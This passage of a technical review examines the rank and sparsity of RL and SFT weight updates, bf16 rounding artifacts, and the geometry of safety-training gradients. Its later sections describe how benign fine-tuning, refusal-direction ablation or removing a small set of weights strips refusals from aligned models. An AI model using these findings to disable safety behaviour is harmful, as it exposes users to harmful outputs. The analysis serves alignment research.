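The most-cited measurement for reinforcement learning comes from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared released checkpoints from before and after RL, counting DPO and similar methods as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Even so, the updates averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of full rank in the four RL models whose rank the paper reports.

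A sparse matrix can have full rank, as the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix does even though 99.9% of its entries are zero. It is harder to tell whether the weights really stayed the same, because the checkpoints were in bf16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves a weight of 0.02 by less than half that distance, saving the model in bf16 erases the change.

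Some training runs keep the weights in bf16 throughout, so small steps may never accumulate. AdamW usually moves a weight by about the learning rate or less at each step. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which Mukherjee and colleagues used in their own DPO experiment, a weight of 0.02 needs about 120 steps in the same direction to reach the next rounding boundary. A higher-precision copy of the weights can accumulate those steps, but without one, ordinary rounding discards each step.

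Altaf ran into this problem. In a first set of runs with bf16 weights, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most about 0.001% stayed unchanged in any run, including the DPO runs. Altaf also cites Hanqing Zhu and colleagues (2025) on how low precision can make RL updates look sparse.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if it changes by no more than 10⁻⁵. In their appendix, they repeat the calculation with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, and the unchanged share falls from 96% to 72% for one model and from 81% to 52% for another. In other models the share hardly changes, so the tolerance explains part of the sparsity in some checkpoints but not the overall pattern.

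Rounding could also explain why different runs seem to change the same weights. Two DPO runs with different seeds had about 60% of their changed weights in common, compared with 37% by chance. bf16 values are more finely spaced near zero, so a change of a given size is more likely to survive rounding if the weight is small. Runs that start from the same model have the same small weights, so they would show some overlap even if training moved every weight.

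Mukherjee and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that RL trains on answers the model was already likely to give. They found that supervised training on such answers also left 69% to 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unlikely answers left only about 7% unchanged. This is compatible with rounding, because likely answers may lead to smaller net changes, which rounding then removes when the model is saved.

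Their strongest evidence for a real subnetwork is a second training run in which they froze all the weights that had not changed in the first. The resulting model performed at least as well on average as the fully trained one, and more than 90% of its weights matched that model's to within 10⁻⁵. All of them matched to within 10⁻⁴, but at this learning rate a weight needs about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. The experiment shows that updating the frozen weights was unnecessary, but not that ordinary training would have left them unchanged.

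Rounding can also raise the apparent rank of an update. Suppose training adds 0.0001 to every weight in a matrix, which is a rank-one update. When the result is saved in bf16, a weight of 0.02 changes by about 0.00012 and a weight of 0.05 doesn't change. Since large and small weights are scattered across the matrix, these uneven changes are too, and the saved update probably has close to full rank.

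Rounding error can obscure most of an update's singular values, as it does in the later stages of OLMo 2 1B. Altaf simulated the rounding errors for each pair of checkpoints and counted the update's singular values that were larger than rounding alone would produce. For most instruction-tuned models, more than 90% were larger, but the share was 13% for OLMo's DPO stage and 3% for its RL stage. The threshold count still put both updates above 90% of full rank. Their stable ranks were about 27 times lower than that of rounding noise, but Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from such small updates.

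Many other RL updates are similarly small. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) measured most of their updates at 0.1% to 0.5% of the size of the weights. Neighbouring bf16 numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8% of their value, so a typical change is smaller than the gap between two numbers the format can represent. Rounding probably doesn't fully explain the high rank counts, since Altaf's 32-bit DPO update was also at 97% by threshold count. But because of rounding, a figure such as 99.8% of full rank is a poor guide to what RL did.

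### The part of an update that changes behaviour

Counts, stable ranks and sparsity figures describe the structure of an update. To find out which part of it is useful, researchers have to remove or weaken some of it and test the resulting model.

Wu and colleagues proposed an editing method called Timber, which uses the entropy effective rank of the update as a cutoff. It keeps that many of the strongest directions and shrinks the rest, which they reported improves the model. In Altaf's test on Qwen3-0.6B, this cutoff kept 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy, so Timber hardly changed the update. Accuracy on 1,319 GSM8K problems was 62.3% with or without it. Scaling the whole update by about 0.75 raised accuracy to 65.8%, but may have lowered accuracy on a harder science test. Altaf did not reproduce the five-point gain that Wu and colleagues report for Timber on that science test,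 but used different prompts and shorter answers, and could not rule out a gain of one to three points.

A more drastic edit kept only as many directions as the stable rank, about an eighth of the total on average, and removed 59% of the energy. Accuracy on 300 problems fell by 4.2 points. We can't infer from this drop how much of what the model learned in post-training lies in the strong directions, because the base model already scores 59.5% on GSM8K when its prompt includes worked examples.

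Cai and colleagues (2025) reportedly found a more extreme case in reinforcement learning, where a single rank-one component of the update accounts for most of the gain. This would not contradict the reports of nearly full-rank updates, since the earlier example of a signal buried in noise has both properties.

According to Qi and colleagues, Hanqing Zhu and colleagues found that RL steers updates away from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained weights, while SFT more often changes those directions. This doesn't establish the rank of either kind of update, since a rank-one update and a full-rank one could both avoid the strongest directions.

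Qi and colleagues tested which positions matter for performance. They write the pretrained weights as W₀ = UΣVᵀ and express the update in the same terms:

P = UᵀΔWV.

Each diagonal entry of P strengthens or weakens an existing pattern of W₀. The off-diagonal entries, which they call rotation, connect one pattern's input to another pattern's output. If W₀ isn't square, the update may also have a part that P doesn't capture, which they call routing, because it responds to inputs that W₀ maps to zero or produces outputs that W₀ cannot.

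They applied this to twelve families of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and scored them on five mathematics benchmarks. Fine-tuning had improved the average score of 25 models by at least one point. When they removed the diagonal part of the update, 24 of these models stayed within 4.3 points of their score with the full update. The exception was a small model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. Without the diagonal part, it kept reconsidering its answers and used the word "Wait" 172 times per answer, up from 46.

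The 24 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has only 1,000 diagonal entries out of a million, so a random update has 0.1% of its energy there. In all but two of the model families, the diagonal held at most about 1% of the energy, and removing it did as little harm as removing a random part of the same size. In one of the two remaining families, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2, so the diagonal was less important than its size suggested. In the other, the DeepSeek-R1 case, the diagonal was more important than its size suggested.

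The tests of the other two parts, rotation and routing, are more relevant to the popular claim. After RL, either part alone was often enough to recover most of the gain, although the two don't overlap. After SFT, one more often did clearly better than the other. So even if one component of an update is sufficient, the rest isn't necessarily useless, and the same caution applies to a rank-one component. These results also don't imply that the update is low-rank, because each part could have nearly full rank.

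Qi and colleagues also report that separate SFT and RL runs on Qwen3-14B produced almost identical updates, and conclude that data and computation matter more than the choice of algorithm. The updates were 8.4% and 8.3% of the size of the weights, while most RL updates in the study were below 0.5%. The two updates may also look alike because both runs started from a checkpoint other than the one listed, so that both measurements include the same large difference between the checkpoints. Altaf's experience with OLMo 2 shows how easily this can happen.

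Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained models on a card game and tested them with changed card values. Performance under the changed rules peaked early in SFT and then declined, and RL recovered part of the lost performance. The singular values of the weights hardly changed while the singular vectors rotated, which also suggests that forgetting is related to the directions of the weights rather than their strengths. However, a small random update would also leave the singular values nearly unchanged, as it would the effective rank, so reversing the changes provides more informative evidence.

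*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, restored the singular vectors that belong to the largest 20% of singular values. This recovered 70% to 80% of the performance under changed rules. But 20% of the directions in a matrix 4,096 wide is about 800, far more than a typical LoRA rank, and the models' accuracy on this test was below 20% throughout.

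Training with LoRA gives a more direct estimate of the rank a task needs. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on programming instructions, LoRA reached 36% on a coding benchmark after four epochs at rank 16 and 42% at rank 64. Rank 256 reached 50%, matching the best result of full fine-tuning. On a general mixture of instructions and conversations, which is closer to ordinary alignment training, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality even at lower ranks.

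## How concentrated safety gradients are, and what that means for durability

Altaf used matched controls and found nothing unusual in the rank of updates from instruction data, but those instructions were general. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is a narrower task, and two groups report that it produces strongly concentrated gradients. So the last step in the argument, that alignment data concentrate gradient energy more than other data do, might still hold for safety training.

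### The gradient of one refusal

*Safety at One Shot* measures how concentrated safety gradients are, using harmful questions paired with refusals. For each weight matrix of a chat model, it computes the gradient of the loss on the refusal and the share of that gradient's energy in the largest singular directions.

| Directions kept | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
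| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top 20 directions of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would hold less than 2% of the energy, so these gradients are far from random. But the table has no figures for other kinds of data, so we can't tell from it whether safety gradients are more concentrated than others.

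The shortness of the refusals may explain much of the effect, because a gradient's rank can't exceed the number of tokens used to compute it. Most of the experiments use one example, which pairs a seven-word question with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." It probably has fewer than 100 tokens, even with the markers that a chat format adds. A 40-token text on any subject gives a gradient whose top 20 directions hold at least half of the energy and whose top 40 hold all of it.

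The same bound implies that the top 100 directions would hold all of the energy if each gradient came from one such example, but in the table they hold only 95% to 98%. The error from rounding to 16 bits is far too small to explain the missing 2% to 5%. The gradients may therefore come from longer texts or from several examples at once, but the paper doesn't give the token counts needed to check this. Repeating the measurement on harmless answers of the same length would be a useful control.

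*Safety at One Shot* also compares the gradient of a single refusal with the average gradient over its whole set of 256 examples. Their output patterns overlap by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 means that the larger span contains the smaller one. The significance of these scores depends on how many directions the comparison keeps, which the formula doesn't specify. If it kept 20 from each gradient, unrelated gradients would score about 0.005. But the 256 examples, at 30 tokens each, contain about 7,700 tokens, enough for the average gradient of a 4,096-wide matrix to have full rank. If the comparison kept all of that gradient's directions, any other gradient would score 1.

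In the paper's experiments, training on 100 harmful question-answer pairs raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of compliance with harmful test requests from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten passes over a single refusal then lowered it to zero. In Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, one refusal lowered the rate from nearly 99% to 16.4% and 10.0% respectively, slightly below where each model had started. A single refusal was also enough to restore safety after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and scores on mathematics, database queries and dialogue summaries hardly changed.

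One example that worked about as well as a proper refusal answers the request "Tell me something bad" with "I don't understand what you're asking for." The models may therefore be learning to open with a brush-off without learning much about harm. One repaired model refused a request about weapons and added "Please follow safety guidelines", which nearly matches the end of its only training example. A model that had only learned to brush people off would do badly on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, but the tests of general ability don't focus on these.

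Fast recovery is also weak evidence that safety depends on few directions. The paper proves that if the curvature has a low effective rank r, the number of training steps needed doesn't depend on the number of weights. Its bound on the number of steps grows with r, but under the paper's other assumptions, a textbook result for gradient descent without noise gives a bound that doesn't contain r. The paper supports the low-rank assumption with the singular values of the gradient, but the rank of a gradient matrix doesn't determine how many directions in weight space are sharply curved.

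### Refusals compared with science answers

Guo and colleagues used science exam questions as a control. They estimated the empirical Fisher of Llama 3.1 8B from 100 harmful requests, with refusals as the targets, and again from 100 science questions, with the correct answers as the targets. In each module they kept the 64 largest eigenvalues. Across modules, the top direction accounted for 0.491 of their sum for refusals and 0.271 for science. The gap was widest near the output, with shares of 0.718 and 0.223 in the next-to-last layer. The difference was much smaller in the number of eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff, which was 8 for refusals and 11 for science.

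This is the most direct evidence that gradient energy is more concentrated for safety data than for something else. But energy includes the mean gradient, and the figures could arise without any concentration of gradient variance. Suppose the 100 gradients have equal lengths and every pair has the same cosine c. The top eigenvector then points along the mean gradient, and every example has exactly the same slope along it, so the variance in that direction is zero. Its share of the top 64 eigenvalues is

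(1 + 99c) / (64 + 36c).

This equals 0.49 when c is about 0.37, and 0.27 when c is about 0.18. Refusals might resemble one another more than science answers do. Subtracting the mean gradient before computing the eigenvalues would show how much of the concentration comes from variance.

Refusals are repetitive. Of the 14 samples that *Safety at One Shot* prints, 12 begin with "I cannot". GPT-4o wrote the refusals that Guo and colleagues used, so those probably repeat stock phrases too, whereas answers to science questions depend on the question. If a shared opening supplied 37% of each gradient's energy and the rest were unrelated across examples, the cosine would be 0.37. Separating the effect of safety from that of repetition would require harmless questions that all receive the same stock reply, and refusals that all use different words. Neither paper includes this comparison.

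Guo and colleagues also tracked the top eigenvalue during training. Fine-tuning on 10,000 refusals lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers, which they interpret as a flatter safety geometry. However, the 100 test examples were drawn from those same 10,000 refusals. An empirical Fisher shrinks as a model fits its targets. In the earlier logistic example, raising the probability p of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the squared gradient by a factor of 100 but the curvature only about fivefold. Most of the measured flattening could therefore come from the model fitting its training examples well.

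Fine-tuning the model on 100 harmless examples then raised the top eigenvalue for refusals 11.2-fold in one type of module in the last layer. In a matching experiment on a model trained for science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold. Some of the rise for refusals may reflect a worse fit, since an increase in 1 − p from 0.05 to 0.17 would be enough to produce a rise that large. But a worse fit alone should raise the eigenvalues throughout the network, and in the middle layers they kept falling, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

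A further test by Guo and colleagues is only weak evidence that safety breaks in the last layer. They copied the internal state at the first position of the answer from the safe model into the damaged one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. A high figure was almost guaranteed whichever layer had caused the damage, because only a final rescaling and the output matrix come between that state and the probabilities of the first word.

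### The first few tokens

Safety training changes a model's output mainly at the start of an answer, a pattern that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues named shallow alignment. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' next-token predictions falls from about 1.8 at the beginning of the answer to about 0.5 later.

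Bach and colleagues argue that gradients weaken over the course of an answer for two reasons. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that matter for early tokens receive gradients from many terms of the loss. The first reason is doubtful for a transformer, where predictions at every position pass through the same number of layers and attention gives each position direct access to all earlier tokens. Both reasons would apply to any text, so neither would distinguish safety training from other training.

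Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a different explanation, based on what the base model already predicts. If a token has probability p, its error signal at the output is roughly 1 − p in size, so tokens that the model already predicts with high probability contribute little to the gradient. A base model may seldom open with a refusal, but once an answer begins "I cannot", it tends to continue refusing. The gradient therefore comes mostly from the opening tokens. Lyu and colleagues derive this for both SFT and DPO at the start of training, assuming that the base model gives each later token a probability close to 1.

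Lyu and colleagues' measurements support only a weaker version of that assumption. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rises steeply over the first few positions and then levels off. They argue that values of around 0.5 are high for ordinary language, but at 0.5 their bound no longer guarantees a small gradient.

The opening of a refusal could still dominate training if its gradients are similar across examples. Suppose the first token of each refusal has probability 0.01, each of the 20 later tokens has probability 0.5, and different tokens give perpendicular gradients. The first token then contributes only about 16% of the squared length of one example's gradient. But if the first-token gradients of 100 examples all point the same way and the later-token gradients are unrelated across examples, the first token contributes about 95% of the squared length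 of the mean gradient.

A gradient that comes mostly from a few tokens is mostly the sum of a few rank-one terms, so concentration over token positions would also concentrate the singular values of the gradient matrix. This would result from stock openings, which are also common in harmless data such as customer-service replies.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues also suggests that the opening of an answer matters most. Training on 100 harmless examples raised a safety-trained model's compliance with harmful requests to 59.6%. Starting every answer with "I'm sorry" then cut it to 2.1% without changing the weights. In a model with less safety training, the same opening cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9%. Most of the models' ability to continue a refusal evidently remained.

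### Small edits that are enough

Other evidence for low-dimensional safety comes from edits that switch refusals on or off. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites two such results. Arditi and colleagues found "refusal directions" in models' internal activations, and removing them makes aligned models comply with harmful requests. Wei and colleagues found that low-rank changes to the weights degrade safety.

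A refusal direction is a unit vector u in activation space, not weight space. To remove it from the output of a weight matrix W, you replace W with W − uuᵀW, which is a rank-one change. That this edit disables refusals doesn't mean that safety training made a rank-one update, because removing one part of a mechanism can disable it even if it has many parts.

The usual way of finding the direction can also make safety look simpler than it is. It subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gives a single vector however many directions matter. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a model where safety depends on several independent features, this difference recovers only one dimension of the space those features span, no matter how much data is available.

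An edit can change few weights without being low-rank. Springer and colleagues cite another finding by Wei's team, that removing a particular 3% of the weights destroys safe behaviour, while removing a random 3% has little effect. If the removed weights are scattered across a large matrix, the change to that matrix probably has full rank.

Small edits can also restore or add safety. *Safety at One Shot* restores refusals by adding a multiple of the safety gradient's top 20 singular directions to each matrix. The model remains unsafe if the multiple is too small and refuses harmless requests if it is too large. Llama 2 7B has 224 attention and feed-forward matrices, so even this low-rank edit combines 4,480 rank-one patterns.

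Wang and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters in five layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B, starting from directions associated with the difference between safe and unsafe answers. The resulting model responded safely to 99.6% of test requests, 7.4 percentage points better than full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning used a fifth of the learning rate. They describe ordinary LoRA, which starts from random directions, as consistently worse than full fine-tuning for safety. A rank-16 update can evidently be enough for safety, but whether training finds a good one may depend on where it starts.

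These results give upper limits on the rank that safe behaviour needs. Even a successful rank-one adapter wouldn't show what training does without a rank limit.

### How harmless training could drift into sensitive directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data often damages a model's safety. This is surprising if safety depends on only a few weight directions, because unrelated fine-tuning should mostly miss them. If safety is sensitive to d of a model's n weight directions, a random update has on average only d/n of its squared length in them. For 100 sensitive directions among three billion weights, that is about three parts in 100 million. Springer and colleagues try to explain why the damage still occurs.

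They first assume that the aligned model already answers exactly as its developers intend. A small change Δθ in the weights then has a safety cost of about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix for the intended answers. They add three conditions on the starting point, in which g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its Hessian:

- F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
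- g has almost no component along those d sensitive directions.
- Hg does have a component along them.

Under gradient flow, the weights after a short time t have moved by

−tg + ½t²Hg + …

The first term has no component along the sensitive directions, but the second does, so movement along them grows with t². The damage is quadratic in that movement, so it grows with t⁴.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, its safety loss is ½λx², and its fine-tuning loss is −y + cxy. At (0, 0), the fine-tuning gradient lies entirely along y, but as y grows, the gradient gains a component along x. After a short time t, y is about t and x is about −½ct². The safety loss is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time makes it about 16 times as large.

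The general proof has a gap, because the quadratic approximation to the safety loss has an error that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ at small t. If the safety loss in the example is instead ½λ(x + ½cy²)², the Fisher matrix at the starting point is the same and all three conditions still hold. But the low-loss region curves along with the path, so the damage grows only as t⁸. An appendix that lets the sensitive directions rotate during training adds a condition that would rule out this case, but the main text treats such rotation as a minor correction.

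Even with the gap repaired, the argument would not support the popular claim about SGD, because gradient flow has no noise and the low-rank matrix is F, not the fine-tuning update.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, then compared an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, with how harmful the resulting models were. These experiments don't test the fourth-power law. With full fine-tuning, the score was high for harmful answers and bad medical or financial advice, and lower for most ordinary data. But it failed to flag 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on these raised the harmfulness of Llama 3.2 3B from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so it may partly measure how far each dataset moved the weights.

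For LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Fine-tuning also did not always make models more harmful. After LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics problems, the Llama model's harmfulness was 1.10, practically the same as before.

### How quickly safety is lost

Guo and colleagues found much greater damage. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless instruction examples, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With rank-32 LoRA, compliance after the same 100 examples was 2.4%. After 5,000 examples, compliance was 71.2% with full fine-tuning and 44.8% with LoRA, so limiting the rank delayed the loss of safety but didn't prevent it.

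LoRA may protect safety because it changes the model less, not because its updates are low-rank. Full fine-tuning on the 100 examples also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%, while LoRA left it at 68.2%. After 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning had reduced accuracy to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A run that does this much general damage is weak evidence that safety is especially fragile. Qwen2.5 7B is a better test because it lost less than five points on MMLU after 100 examples. Its compliance with harmful requests still rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

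Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Fine-tuning the original Llama model on them still raised compliance to 52.7% or 66.7%, depending on the method, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Conflict between individual gradients therefore affects how much safety the model loses, but avoiding the worst conflicts isn't enough to preserve safety.

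Safety also returned quickly. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten refusals were enough to bring compliance back to zero, and after 5,000 examples it took 50. We would expect both the rapid loss and the rapid recovery if the main change is in how the model opens its answers. Neither requires a low-rank change to the weights.

### Directions that other abilities share

Safety could depend on a few directions that also matter for everything else the model does. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe and colleagues could not separate any safety subspace from the model's general learning. Guo and colleagues cite this work to support the view that safety is low-dimensional, but a small subspace need not be specific to safety. Guo and colleagues' comparison with science questions measures how steeply each set of eigenvalues falls, so it would give the same figures even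 if refusals and science shared the same top direction.

If useful learning and safety depend on the same directions, safety would be harder to protect, because defences that try to keep fine-tuning updates out of the sensitive subspace would block some useful learning too. The argument by Springer and colleagues would also need a different starting assumption, since the gradient of a harmless task would often have a sizeable component along the sensitive directions from the start. Movement along them would then grow with t and the damage with t², so safety would start to erode at the first step, without curvature having to steer updates into those directions.
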